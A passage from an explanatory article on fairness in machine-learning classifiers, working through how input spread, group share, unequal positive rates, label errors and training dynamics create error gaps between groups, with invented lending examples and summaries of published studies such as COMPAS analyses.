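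For someone in group +, the weighted sum has a fixed part, m, and a random part with standard deviation √Δ. The label is positive if m + b plus the random part is above zero. In group − the offset has the opposite sign. The positive rate is therefore

P(Y = 1) = Φ((±m + b)/√Δ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t. With m = 0.5 and b = 0, the positive rates are:

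| Spread Δ | Positive rate, group + | Positive rate, group − |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 24% |
| 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 2 | 64% | 36% |
| 8 | 57% | 43% |

Every row uses the same rule and the same cloud centres. A tight cloud lies mostly on one side of the dividing line. As the cloud widens, more of its points fall on the other side, so the positive rate moves towards 50%. If m and b are both zero, the line passes through the centre of the cloud and the positive rate is 50% at any spread.

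A group is easier to classify when one label is much more common than the other. A program that identified only the group and always predicted its more common label would be right 76% of the time at a spread of 0.5 and 64% at a spread of 2.

An offset also lowers the error of a less extreme classifier. Suppose its weights have a correlation of 0.8 with the true rule, the rest of the weights is unrelated to the offset, and its threshold is zero. If m = 0, the cloud is centred and the classifier gets about 20.5% of records wrong at any spread. If m = 0.5, the cloud is off-centre and it gets about 17% wrong at a spread of 0.5 and 19.5% at a spread of 2.

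### Results on spread, share and group-label correlation

In their main experiment on spread, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues gave both groups the same rule, set m = 0.5 and b = 0, and used half as many records as inputs (α = 0.5). They varied the two groups' spreads at group shares of 10%, 30% and 50%.

When the two groups had equal shares of the records, the more widely spread group had the lower accuracy, and the accuracies were equal only when the spreads were equal. Even with 10% of the records, the smaller group had the higher accuracy at some combinations of spreads. A tightly clustered group can therefore be classified more accurately than a group with nine times as many records.

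Part of this result probably comes from label balance. Because b stayed at zero, reducing a group's spread also made its labels less balanced, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Adjusting the threshold b along with the spread could separate them by keeping the label balance fixed. For group +, for example, a spread of 2 with b = 0.5 gives the same 76% positive rate as a spread of 0.5 with b = 0.

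Sarao Mannelli and colleagues apply the result to drug trials. Researchers often left women out, and one justification was that hormonal changes make women's measurements more variable. In the model, greater variability within a group is a reason to include more people from it.

Another experiment used equal spreads, so it tests the effects of group share and group-label correlation. Even when both groups followed the same rule, which a linear classifier can represent exactly, the accuracy ratio fell below 0.8 over a large range of settings where one group was small and m was well above zero. The gap disappeared when m was zero and the rules were identical.

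The proposed explanation is that the classifier overfits to the larger group. If most of that group's labels are negative, a classifier with little data can learn to predict negative too often and miss positives in the smaller group. With more data (higher α), the ratio was below 0.8 in a narrower range of settings.

More data cannot remove the gap in the same way when the rules differ, because no single linear classifier can then be right for both groups. That might seem a reason to train a separate classifier for each group. With a 10% share and similar rules, however, the smaller group did better with the joint classifier, which could also learn from the other group's records. The exception was very small data sets, where joint training could hurt the smaller group. (Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also propose a compromise, two coupled classifiers.)

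### How far the model applies

The lender with 10,000 records and 20 inputs has α = 500, while the experiment on spread used α = 0.5. The lender would need 20,000 inputs to reach that value with the same number of records. The experiment is therefore more relevant to images, genetic data and text than to a short loan form.

The model leaves out most dependencies between real inputs, gives the inputs equal spread in all directions, and has no proxies beyond the offset. The labelling rules and the classifier are both linear.

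Their tests on real data provide little evidence about spread. They took 20,000 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and converted them into numbers with a network trained on other images. They then predicted whether a person had wavy hair, with lipstick wearers as one group and everyone else as the other. As the group shares changed, the advantage switched from one group to the other, as it does in the model. They found a similar pattern in a survey of American medical spending, with people grouped by age.

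Both tests changed the groups' shares but not their spreads. Wavy hair was chosen because its error curves were symmetric, and other attributes gave quite different curves. The tests are a fair illustration of how a group's share can affect errors, but they don't confirm the results on spread.

### When the more varied group has the advantage

Under other conditions, a wide spread helps a group. Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, used the same kind of artificial data with an unlimited stream of new records. In one experiment they set the offset to zero and gave the groups slightly different rules, so the classifier had to compromise. The group with the larger product of share and standard deviation, ρ√Δ, ended up with the advantage. (The favoured group can change before that point, as a later section explains.)

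Training to minimise squared error gives records with large inputs more influence. With long training in small steps, the classifier's weights approach an average of the two groups' rules, with each rule weighted by the group's share of the data times the standard deviation of its inputs (ρ√Δ). When the groups make up 80% and 20% of the data, the smaller group's rule gets more weight only if its inputs have more than four times the larger group's standard deviation.

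This is consistent with the earlier experiment, where both groups had the same rule and the classifier had too little data to learn it. When data is plentiful and the groups' rules conflict, each group's errors depend on how closely the classifier follows that group's rule. A team that finds a wide spread of inputs in one group should therefore also check whether the groups need different rules and how many records it has per input.

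Jain and colleagues found that differences in image brightness act like differences in spread. They assigned four kinds of object from CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, to each group and trained a small neural network to separate the kinds labelled positive from those labelled negative. The darker group needed a larger share of the records to reach the same loss as the brighter group, and that share rose as the difference in brightness grew. Standardising the images beforehand, a common step, did not prevent this. When they directly changed the brightness of one group of handwritten digits, the network learned the brighter images faster.

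To study how model size interacts with the spread of inputs, Subramonian and colleagues compared the error gap between two groups when one regression model was trained on both and when a separate model was trained on each. Even when the groups had equal shares of the data, the joint model could have the larger gap. This happened consistently when the inputs and the model's adjustable parameters each outnumbered the records. Stronger penalties on large weights, or a short training time, brought the two gaps close together.

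In another experiment, some inputs varied in the smaller group and were constant in the larger. Foreign income on a loan form could be such an input. The smaller group's error rose sharply at certain model sizes, and the rise was steeper when those inputs varied more. In some settings, a gap in error between the groups remained however large the model became. It is therefore worth checking for inputs that are constant, or nearly constant, in only one group.

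### Measurement error that is the same for everyone

In the income example, the smaller group's records contained more error. But *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2019) shows that even equal error can produce a gap. Its model predicts a number, such as an exam score, from the recorded inputs. The paper assumes unlimited records, a correct target, the same straight-line relationship in both groups, and random error of the same size in everyone's inputs.

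Error in an input makes the fitted line too flat. People with very high recorded values have, on average, errors that raised those values, so the best prediction for them is closer to the overall average. With one input, the error multiplies the slope by V/(V + U), where V is the variance of the true input across everyone and U is the variance of the error.

In one worked example, the target equals the true input, but the model sees the input with measurement error of variance 1. In two thirds of people, the true input has average 1 and variance 0.5. In the rest, it has average 4 and variance 1. The variance of the true input across everyone is 8/3, so a single linear model fitted to both groups has a slope of 8/11 instead of 1. Its predictions are on average 0.27 too high in the larger group and 0.55 too low in the smaller one. The average squared error is 0.64 in the larger group and 0.90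 in the smaller.

If Λ = U/(V + U), the gap in squared error in this one-input case is

gap = Λ² × |(V₁ − V₀) − (p₁ − p₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)²|

where V₀ and V₁ are the groups' variances, p₀ and p₁ their shares, and μ₀ and μ₁ their averages. Of the gap of 0.26, the difference in spread contributes 0.04. The rest arises because the smaller group's average is further from the overall average. If the groups have the same average or the same share, only the difference in spread matters.

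Adding the group column gives each group its own baseline. Predictions are then right on average in both groups, and the squared errors fall to 0.34 and 0.52. But predictions for two people with the same true input, one from each group, now differ by 1.8 on average. Khani and Liang treat this as a separate kind of unfairness.

The difference in spread remains even if each group gets its own line, and the errors are then 0.33 and 0.50. This error is irreducible, so more records cannot remove it. Khani and Liang suggest repeating the measurements so that a team can estimate the error and correct for it.

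The more varied group may do better on the lender's yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a label is positive when the true input is above a cut-off, and both groups have their average at the cut-off. With the same variances of 0.5 and 1, and a measurement error variance of 1, the best classifier is wrong for about 30% of the less varied group and 25% of the more varied one. People in the less varied group tend to be closer to the cut-off, so the same measurement error pushes more of them across it.

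Khani and Liang also added equal error to every input except group membership in three real data sets. In data on crime rates in 1,994 American communities, where the groups' inputs had very different spreads, the gap in squared error grew as they added error. It did not grow between men and women in data on 20,798 law students, where the spreads were similar. Between white and non-white law students, it grew only when the group column was left out, as the formula predicts when the groups' shares of the data are very unequal. These data sets fit the theory well, but each already contained an unknown amount of error.

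### Evidence from image classes and anomaly detection

Kaushik and colleagues compared classes of objects, such as breeds of dog, instead of groups of people. In simulations with equally large classes, they increased the spread of one class by multiplying all its eigenvalues by the same factor. That class's error rose steeply, and the other's rose a little. When one class had small eigenvalues in every direction, both classes had their lowest error, but the gap between them was wider than when the two classes had the same eigenvalues.

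They then tested 11 image networks on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes with about 1,300 training images each. Classes with larger eigenvalues tended to have lower accuracy. For each network, they found the eigenvalue most negatively correlated with accuracy, and these correlations averaged −0.69. Picking the strongest correlation exaggerates the relationship somewhat, but a curve fitted to the whole spectrum gave a correlation of −0.68.

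The spread of a class depended on the network as well as the images. On average, 31% of classes moved by more than 100 places in the accuracy ranking from one network to another. A team that measures spread only in the raw images may therefore miss a difference that arises inside the network.

The effect of input variability is less consistent in anomaly detection, in which a program flags unusual records without labels. Ding and colleagues simulated two groups of 1,000 people and increased the variance of one group's inputs. When the true outliers formed a separate cluster, the four detectors they tested performed well. When the outliers were scattered, all four wrongly flagged more normal people in the more varied group, and their overall performance fell.

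Livanos and Davidson (2024), in *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*, tested two detectors on 63,233 face photographs from two collections, with 111 descriptive tags such as "beard" or "grey hair". Both detectors flag images that a neural network cannot compress well. For each tag, they calculated the ratio between how often each detector flagged people with the tag and how often it flagged people without it. They call this ratio disparate impact, but it compares flagging rates, not accuracy.

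They measured four properties of each group:

- how much worse the network compressed its images than everyone else's;
- its share of the photographs;
- how much of the compression error came from outside the face, for example from hats or backgrounds;
- how often the tag itself was wrong.

All four correlated with unequal flagging, the first most strongly and group share least, but none explained it alone. On CelebA, for example, one detector flagged people with bags under their eyes 1.31 times as often as others, although the network compressed their images almost as well as other people's.

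Livanos and Davidson conclude that the four properties together explain the pattern. But their statistical model uses whichever property fits best for each group, so it would fit fairly well by luck. To check this, they generated 10,000 synthetic data sets with similar correlations, and the model almost never fit those as well. That suggests the properties complement each other, but a team can't use the result to predict which of them will matter for a new group.

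The measure of variation outside the face was also a weak test of spread, since for one detector on CelebA it was between 22% and 24% for nearly every tag. The choice of detector and collection made a bigger difference. In CelebA, one detector flagged bearded people 3.2 times as often as others, and the other detector flagged them 1.3 times as often. In the other collection, both ratios were below 1.1.

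## Positive rates that differ between groups

A classifier for loan applicants can have different error rates for two groups simply because one group repays more often, even if the lender has unlimited records, correct labels and inputs that vary equally in both groups. Suppose an invented lender uses only a credit score. In both groups, defaulters' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0, and repayers' scores follow one with an average of 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The larger group makes up 80% of applicants, and 40% of its members repay, compared with 10% of the smaller group.

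### One score, three cut-offs

The most accurate rule approves anyone who is more likely to repay than to default. A score of s is e^(2s − 2) times as common among repayers as among defaulters, so the chance of repayment passes one half at

cut-off = 1 + ½ · ln((1 − p)/p)

where p is the positive rate. This gives 1.20 for the larger group and 2.10 for the smaller. A lender that cannot see the group has to work with the overall rate of 34%, which gives 1.33 for everyone.

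| Invented example | Larger group, own cut-off (1.20) | Smaller group, own cut-off (2.10) | Larger group, shared cut-off (1.33) | Smaller group, shared cut-off (1.33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 78.7% | 46.1% | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| False positive rate | 11.5% | 1.8% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Positive predictive value | 82.1% | 74.1% | 84.5% | 47.6% |
| Share approved | 38.4% | 6.2% | 35.4% | 15.7% |
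| Error | 15.4% | 7.0% | 15.6% | 10.8% |

With separate cut-offs, the gap in true positive rates is 33 points, although the score separates repayers from defaulters equally well in both groups. More data would not change any of these figures. Applicants from the smaller group need a higher score because so few of them repay that a middling score usually belongs to a defaulter. At a score of 1.33, the chance of repayment is 56% in the larger group and 18% in the smaller.

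With the shared cut-off, the classifier recognises 75% of repayers in both groups, and the false positive rates also match. But 84.5% of approved applicants repay in the larger group and only 48% in the smaller. The shared cut-off also misclassifies 10.8% of the smaller group, whereas refusing everyone in it would misclassify 10%. The lender could raise the smaller group's cut-off to 2.49, so that 84.5% of its approved applicants repaid, but the classifier would then recognise only 31% of the group's repayers.

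### Why the criteria conflict

No choice of cut-offs would have met every criterion. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains this with an equation that holds in any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value. For the smaller group with the shared cut-off, the right-hand side is 0.1/0.9 × 0.524/0.476 × 0.748, or 9.1%, as in the table. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, they can have the same FPR only if p is also the same, apart from extreme cases such as a classifier that never makes a false positive.

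Chouldechova applied the equation to a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so with equal predictive values the error rates had to differ between the groups.

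The remaining choice is whether to let the false negative rate, the false positive rate or the predictive value differ between groups. If the predictive values and false positive rates are both equal, the score must miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend. Chouldechova therefore prefers, at least in some cases, to let the predictive values differ.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone chooses a cut-off. Their three conditions are that scores are calibrated in each group, that positives have the same average score in both groups, and that negatives do too.

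The conflict follows from simple algebra. Suppose repayers have an average score of x in both groups, and defaulters an average of y. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its positive rate, so the invented lender needs 0.4x + 0.6y = 0.4 in the larger group and 0.1x + 0.9y = 0.1 in the smaller. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means the score predicts every outcome perfectly.

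The theorem allows two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal positive rates. If the conditions hold only approximately, the data must still be close to one of these exceptions. The result applies to any method of producing scores, including human judgement, even if the method never uses the group.

Demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates, conflicts with equal error rates for a related reason. In a group with positive rate p, a classifier approves a share p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If the error rates are the same in both groups, the approval rates differ by (p₀ − p₁) × (TPR − FPR). This difference is zero only if the positive rates are equal or the classifier approves defaulters as often as repayers, as a lottery would.

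*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) illustrates the effect of different positive rates with a hypothetical bank that preselects mortgage applications. Among the applicants, 33% of the 6,000 experienced workers and 10% of the 2,000 young workers repay on time. A classifier with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups selects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. To select 30% of each group while keeping the true positive rate at 70%, the bank has to accept a false positive rate of 10% for experienced workers and 26% for young ones.

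Bargh and colleagues criticise legal frameworks that test only for equal selection rates. Such a test can fail a classifier whose error rates are equal across groups and pass one that wrongly selects far more people from one group. They recommend checking whether the groups' positive rates differ before relying on the test.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) gives a minimum for the unfairness of a useful classifier. For a yes-or-no decision, the gap in approval rates plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates must be at least the difference in positive rates times (TPR − FPR). The shared cut-off exactly meets this limit, because its error rates are the same for both groups and its approval gap is 0.30 × (0.748 − 0.091), or 19.7 points. If the positive rates were 40% and 35%, the limit for a classifier with the same TPR − FPR would be only 3.3 points.

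They also prove that if the groups' inputs differ at all, a classifier can satisfy any finite list of such criteria and still violate another of the same kind, even when the positive rates are equal.

### How a classifier learns a rate it cannot see

Deleting the group column does not guarantee the same cut-off for both groups. Suppose the lender also records the branch where people apply, and 90% of the smaller group but only 10% of the larger group use the eastern branch. Within each group, repayers and defaulters are equally likely to use it, so the branch gives information only about group membership. But 19% of the eastern branch's applicants repay, compared with 39% elsewhere, and using the branch makes predictions more accurate.

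With the branch column, the best cut-offs are 1.72 at the eastern branch and 1.22 elsewhere. The classifier then recognises 77% of repayers in the larger group and 63% in the smaller. This gap is 14 points, compared with zero without the branch column and 33 with the group column. The classifier recognises only 61% of the eastern branch's repayers, whatever their group, so it also misses repayers from the larger group more often there.

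Ceccon and colleagues measure the strength of proxies by the AUROC for predicting the group, which is 0.90 for the invented branch column alone. But when positive rates differ between groups, any input that predicts the label also predicts the group to some extent. The invented credit score has an AUROC of 0.63 for group membership, although its distribution is the same in both groups among people who repay and among people who default. The AUROCs for two real datasets, COMPAS (0.69) and the Folktables employment data (0.68), are not much higher. Calculating the AUROC separately among positives and among negatives removes this effect. The credit score's AUROC then falls to 0.5, while the branch's stays at 0.90.

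Some developers try to transform the inputs until they no longer reveal the group. Smola and Smola prove that this cannot fully succeed when positive rates differ. If the transformed inputs have the same distribution in the two groups, both overall and among people with the same label, they carry no information about the label. They tested three well-known methods of this kind on three data sets, including Adult and COMPAS. Most results fell well below the theoretical limit, so the methods lost more predictive power than was necessary for the level of unfairness that remained.

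### When the recorded rate is wrong

The analysis so far assumes that the smaller group's recorded positive rate of 10% is its real one. Chouldechova warns that the COMPAS labels may be wrong in a way that differs by group. Researchers see only the offences that come to light, and American police at the time cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If offenders in one group are more likely to be caught, that group's recorded rate will be too high compared with the other's.

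To measure the effect of such errors, Ceccon and colleagues changed a random share of the historically disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data, then tested the classifiers on unaltered labels. As in the table for their experiment on removing records, the gaps in true positive rates are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks a significant change. The last two columns show what happened to each group's true positive rate when all the disadvantaged group's positive labels were changed to negative. The rows run from the strongest proxies to the weakest.

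| Data set and grouping | Gap, none flipped | Gap, 20% flipped | Gap, all flipped | Flipped group's rate, none → all | Other group's rate, none → all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays, gender | 1 | 9* | 48* | 44% → 3% | 46% → 52% |
| Adult, marital status | 36 | 43* | 63* | 29% → 2% | 65% → 65% |
| Crime, ethnicity | 33 | 39 | 67* | 57% → 18% | 90% → 85% |
| Adult, gender | 8 | 21* | 55* | 53% → 5% | 61% → 60% |
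| Fitzpatrick17k skin images, skin type | 9 | 16* | 28* | 61% → 42% | 70% → 70% |
| German credit, age | 7 | 10 | 25* | 82% → 54% | 89% → 79% |
| COMPAS, ethnicity | 17 | 21 | 15 | 68% → 7% | 85% → 22% |
| Folktables (employment), ethnicity | 5 | 5 | 9 | 79% → 66% | 83% → 75% |

Flipping a fifth of the labels widened the gap between men and women in the Adult dataset from 8 to 21 points, and the gap on the chest X-rays from 1 to 9 points. Removing the whole group from training had changed most of these gaps very little.

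A few wrong labels matter so much because they raise the threshold for approval. If a share f of a group's positives are recorded as negatives, the recorded chance of a positive is 1 − f times the real one. A classifier that can recognise the group therefore approves its members only if their real chance is above 1/(2(1 − f)). With 20% of the positives flipped, that threshold is 62.5% instead of 50%. With half flipped, the classifier approves nobody. The results for women in Adult fit this reasonably well. Their true positive rate fell from 53% to 40% with a fifth flipped and to 7% with four fifths flipped.

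If the classifier cannot recognise the group, the mislabelling affects its predictions for everyone. If the groups have the same true chances at each input, the requirement becomes 1/(2(1 − f·g)), where g is the mislabelled group's share of the records. In Folktables that share is 11%, so flipping every positive label in the group would raise the requirement only to 56%. Black defendants are 3,696 of the 6,150 people in the version of the COMPAS data that Chouldechova used. Flipping all their positive labels (here, people who did not reoffend) would leave everyone with at most about a 40% recorded chance of being positive.

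This matches what happened on COMPAS. The logistic regression in the table recognised few positives in either group. A support vector classifier, another standard type, predicted no positives at all, so its gap in true positive rates fell from 18 points to zero. Weak proxies kept the gap small but did not protect the mislabelled group, and on COMPAS the classifiers missed positives in the other group as well.

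If the test labels contain the same errors and the errors are random, the people who still have a positive label are a random sample of the real positives, so the measured true positive rates are correct on average. A team would see the gap but could easily attribute it to a lower positive rate. The measured false positive rate for the mislabelled group would be too high, because some correct approvals would count as mistakes. If the errors follow a pattern that the classifier can learn, as with the late cash payments in an earlier example, the measured true positive rates would be misleading too.

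### What the detection measures cannot tell apart

Ceccon and colleagues propose three measures that a team can compute without clean labels. The first is the difference between the groups' shares of the records, and the second is the AUROC for predicting the group. The third, the separation difference, is meant to reveal label bias and is the average of two differences. One is the advantaged group's AUROC minus the disadvantaged group's. The other is how often the classifier ranks a random positive from the advantaged group above a random negative from the disadvantaged group, minus the same figure with the groups swapped.

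When Ceccon and colleagues flipped labels, the separation difference rose on nearly every data set, though hardly at all on COMPAS, and the other two measures stayed roughly level. But a real difference in positive rates also raises the separation difference, even when every label is correct, as in the invented example. There, a lender that knows each applicant's group ranks repayers from the larger group above defaulters from the smaller group 98% of the time, and repayers from the smaller group above defaulters from the larger group 78% of the time. The groups have the same AUROC, so the separation difference is 0.10.

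Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they give no threshold above which a value should cause concern.

The Data Bias Profile combines the three measures into a short numerical summary, meant to accompany a data set and help a team choose a remedy. Adult, grouped by marital status, has strong proxies and a high separation difference. Deleting the input most closely correlated with marital status greatly reduced the gaps in approvals and true positive rates. The same step had almost no effect in Folktables, where both measures are low.

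The profile correctly predicted where deleting a proxy would narrow the gap, at least in these two cases. Its classification of Adult as a case of label bias is harder to accept, because married people in that data are so much more likely to be high earners that the measure would be raised even if every income were correct.

A second label for the same people can provide evidence missing from the first. Researchers used one to find the racial bias in the health-cost program described earlier. The program predicted costs well for every group, but at the same risk score, Black patients had more active chronic conditions than white patients.

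Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, work out when such a comparison is valid. The second label must be a consequence of the real outcome and have no other link to the group. If the same score then corresponds to different values of that label in the two groups, it also corresponds to different real outcomes. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because a noisy second label can hide a real difference. They also warn that training a separate model for each group can make matters worse if the training label is biased, because each model fits the wrong target more closely.

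### Testing an explanation against the data

Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) show in *How to be fair?* that some explanations of a difference can be checked against the recorded data. They assume that label errors depend only on a person's group and real label, not on the inputs. If a share f of a group's positives are mislabelled and no negatives are, the recorded positive rate cannot exceed 1 − f at any input.

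Suppose the invented smaller group really repays 40% of the time, like the larger group, but the lender has mislabelled three quarters of the group's repayers. The recorded rate is again 10%. But among applicants with a score of 3, only 24% would have a positive label, compared with 86% if the group really repaid 10% of the time. A lender with enough high-scoring applicants could tell these cases apart, provided the labelling errors are unrelated to the score.

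In one of the paper's toy examples, 45 of 63 male job candidates (71%) and 10 of 37 female candidates (27%) have a positive label. Every man with a doctorate has a positive label and every man with only a bachelor's degree has a negative one, so random errors are unlikely to have affected the men's labels. Among women with doctorates, 6 of 9 have a positive label, so errors could have removed at most about a third of the women's positive labels. The women's real rate could be no higher than 41%, still below the men's 71%, so random errors cannot account for the whole difference.

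The same data do fit another explanation, in which men and women with the same degree are equally qualified but a third of the qualified women are wrongly labeled unqualified. In that case, the women's positive rate at every degree level would be two thirds of the men's, as it is in the data. Correcting those labels would raise the women's overall rate to 41%, still below the men's because fewer women have higher degrees. In a second toy example, the data do fit equal overall rates with random labeling errors, but the true rate could be anywhere from 33% to 67%. Favier and colleagues conclude that the data cannot determine the right correction without further assumptions.

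### Training on labels that are noisier for one group

Imposing a fairness criterion on wrong labels can do harm. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2021) gives an example in which all 400 people in group A have correct labels, but a quarter of the 600 people in group B have wrong ones. The most accurate classifier with equal true positive rates on the recorded labels identifies 50% of the positives in each group. On the correct labels, its true positive rates are 50% in A and 67% in B, and it is right about only half of A and 83% of B. Without the criterion, the best single classifier would be right about everyone in A and still right about 83% of B.

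Wang and colleagues propose estimating how often each group's labels are wrong, and then correcting for this both in the training objective and in the fairness criterion. The arithmetic behind such corrections is simple. If a share α of a group's positives are recorded as negative and a share β of its negatives as positive, then

real chance = (recorded chance − β)/(1 − α − β)

With α = 20% and β = 0, a recorded chance of 40% corresponds to a real chance of 50%, so the lender should approve such applicants once their recorded chance reaches 40%. In experiments, the corrected training improved both accuracy and fairness, but α and β are difficult to find.

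The most reliable way to find wrong labels is to check some by hand. In the example from the opening section, 200 of the smaller group's 1,400 recorded defaulters had actually repaid. A lender that checked the payment histories of a random sample of 200 of the 1,400 would find about 29 wrong labels and could estimate the share of wrong labels to within about 5 percentage points.

### Whether a real difference should be corrected

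Few people dispute that a lender should correct label errors that explain a difference in positive rates. People disagree about differences that remain after the labels have been checked and found accurate.

One view is that the classifier should use each group's real positive rate. Mhasawade and colleagues point out that an accurate model that uses group membership, with one cut-off on the predicted chance, makes the best decisions for each group if a given mistake is equally bad in every group. Such a model can fail demographic parity and equalized odds because the groups' data differ, so they consider these criteria potentially misleading in this setting. The invented lender's separate score cut-offs amount to a single cut-off of this kind, since both correspond to a 50% chance of repayment. The objection is that someone who would repay and has a score of 1.5 gets a loan in the larger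 group but not in the smaller one, because of how other people in the smaller group behaved.

Favier and colleagues assume that the data are a distorted record of a fair world. In one version of that world, positive rates are equal across groups. In another, which they call "We're All Equal", people with the same inputs have the same chance of a positive label whatever their group, so the overall rates may differ. A correction can then make the classifier more accurate, if accuracy is measured against the fair world.

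But enforcing a criterion on the distorted data does not always recover the fair model. Suppose the real rates are equal but the lender's files leave out many of one group's repayers. The fair model will then approve a smaller share of that group in the files, so forcing equal approval rates would overcorrect.

Smola and Smola think the choice between equal error rates and equal selection rates depends on the use, and that the first may matter most in criminal justice and the second in hiring. Bargh and colleagues would also address the social causes of unequal positive rates, because no classifier can remove the conflict.

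Equalising positive rates in the training data, by resampling or with weights that balance the labels, does not guarantee that the trained classifier will treat groups equally. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study of hiring data by Sariola and others in which resampling appeared to achieve parity on the usual measures. The researchers still found an absolute disparity of about 10% when they used data from audit studies, which typically compare how employers treat matched applicants from different groups.

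If the invented lender uses the shared cut-off instead of the smaller group's own, it lends to 29 more repayers and 66 more defaulters for every 1,000 applicants from that group. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a refusal harms someone who would have repaid, and how much a default harms both the borrower and the lender.

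## How the favoured group can change during training

The gaps described so far were all measured in finished classifiers. But a learning algorithm usually builds its rule in many small steps, and the group with the higher error early in training may have the lower error later. Teams also stop training at different points, often because computing time is expensive. So two teams with the same data and type of model could each measure the gap correctly and still disagree about which group has the higher error.

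Jain and colleagues worked out how this happens in a case simple enough to solve exactly, with data drawn from the teacher-mixture model described earlier.

### Four numbers that describe the training

The classifier is a list of weights, one for each input. For each record, the program adds up the weighted inputs and compares the sum with the label, which is +1 or −1. It then shifts every weight in proportion to the difference and to the size of that weight's input. It uses each record only once. The learning rate η sets the size of the steps, and the loss is the squared difference between the sum and the label.

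Four numbers are enough to calculate each group's loss at any moment:

- M measures how closely the weights line up with the offset between the two clouds.
- R₊ and R₋ measure how closely they line up with each group's true labelling rule.
- Q is the squared size of the weights.

Jain and colleagues proved that, as the number of inputs grows, the random effects of individual records average out and the four numbers follow smooth curves given by an exact formula. The formula matched a simulation with 1,000 inputs.

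Each curve has a timescale, roughly the amount of training it needs to get most of the way to its final value. Measured in records per input, the timescale is 1/(η(v + Δ̄)) for M and 1/(ηΔ̄) for R₊ and R₋, where v is the squared length of the offset and Δ̄ is the average spread of the two groups, weighted by their shares. M has the shorter timescale because of v, so the weights line up with the offset before they line up with the rules. If the steps are small, the timescale of Q is about half that of R₊ and R₋.

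### Three phases

In one example, the larger group has 75% of the records and a variance of 0.1, while the smaller group has a variance of 0.5. The clouds are far apart (v = 100), and the learning rate η is 0.03. The timescales are about 0.33 records per input for the offset, 84 for the size of the weights and 167 for the rules. With 1,000 inputs, these are about 330, 84,000 and 167,000 records.

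Label imbalance decides the first phase. About 67% of the larger group and 56% of the smaller group have positive labels. The classifier has no adjustable threshold, so weights that line up with the offset must give the two clouds opposite predictions. The larger and more one-sided group determines which cloud gets the positive ones. At the end of this phase the classifier is right about 67% of the larger group and only 44% of the smaller. By the formula, the larger group's loss has fallen from 1.00 to about 0.90, and the smaller group's has risen to about 1.11. (If the groups have opposite majority labels, the same direction suits both, and the more one-sided group gains more.)

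In the second phase, when the two labelling rules are similar, the loss falls faster for the group with more varied inputs, by a factor close to the ratio of the standard deviations, which is 2.2 here. The groups' shares of the data have almost no influence at this stage, so the smaller, more varied group overtakes the larger one.

In the third phase, group share starts to matter, and the group with the larger product of share and standard deviation ends up ahead, as described earlier. The product is 0.75 × √0.1 = 0.24 for the larger group and 0.25 × √0.5 = 0.18 for the smaller one, so the larger group regains its lead.

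### Why the more varied group leads and then falls back

Without an offset, the first phase disappears and the final rule is exact for small training steps. Under this rule, a group's score is its share of the records times the square root of its spread. A group with 20% of the records and a spread of 25 scores 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, so it is favoured over a group with 80% of the records and a spread of 1, which scores 0.8.

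The next table shows a case in which the favoured group changes during training. Its values come from applying the formulas, with very small steps, to another of Jain and colleagues' examples. The larger group has 80% of the records and a spread of 0.1, the smaller group has a spread of 1, and the two labelling rules have a similarity of 0.9.

| Size of the weights, as a share of their final size | Loss, larger group | Loss, smaller group | Overall loss |
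|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 90% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Squared loss penalises a sum that is too large as well as one that is too small. The smaller group's inputs are larger, so small weights already give that group sums of about the right size. The larger group needs bigger weights, and as training increases the weights, the smaller group's sums become too large. The smaller group's loss rises from 0.40 to 0.64 while the overall loss keeps falling.

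Error rates behave differently from the loss. A decision depends only on whether the sum is positive, so doubling every weight changes no decision. If the weights start at zero, the formulas imply that they grow without changing direction. The classifier then misclassifies 6.3% of the larger group and 8.0% of the smaller at every stage, so a team that tracked only error rates would miss the change in which group has the lower loss. With an offset, the weights change direction during training, so the group with the higher error rate can change too.

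The learning rate η also affects the final loss. With a single group, it multiplies that loss by 1/(1 − ηΔ/2), where Δ is the spread of the group's inputs. At η = 0.1, this adds 5% to the loss for a spread of 1 and doubles it for a spread of 10. A large learning rate therefore puts the more varied group at a disadvantage and can reverse the rule for which group is favoured at the end of training.

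### Tests on digits, photographs and deeper networks

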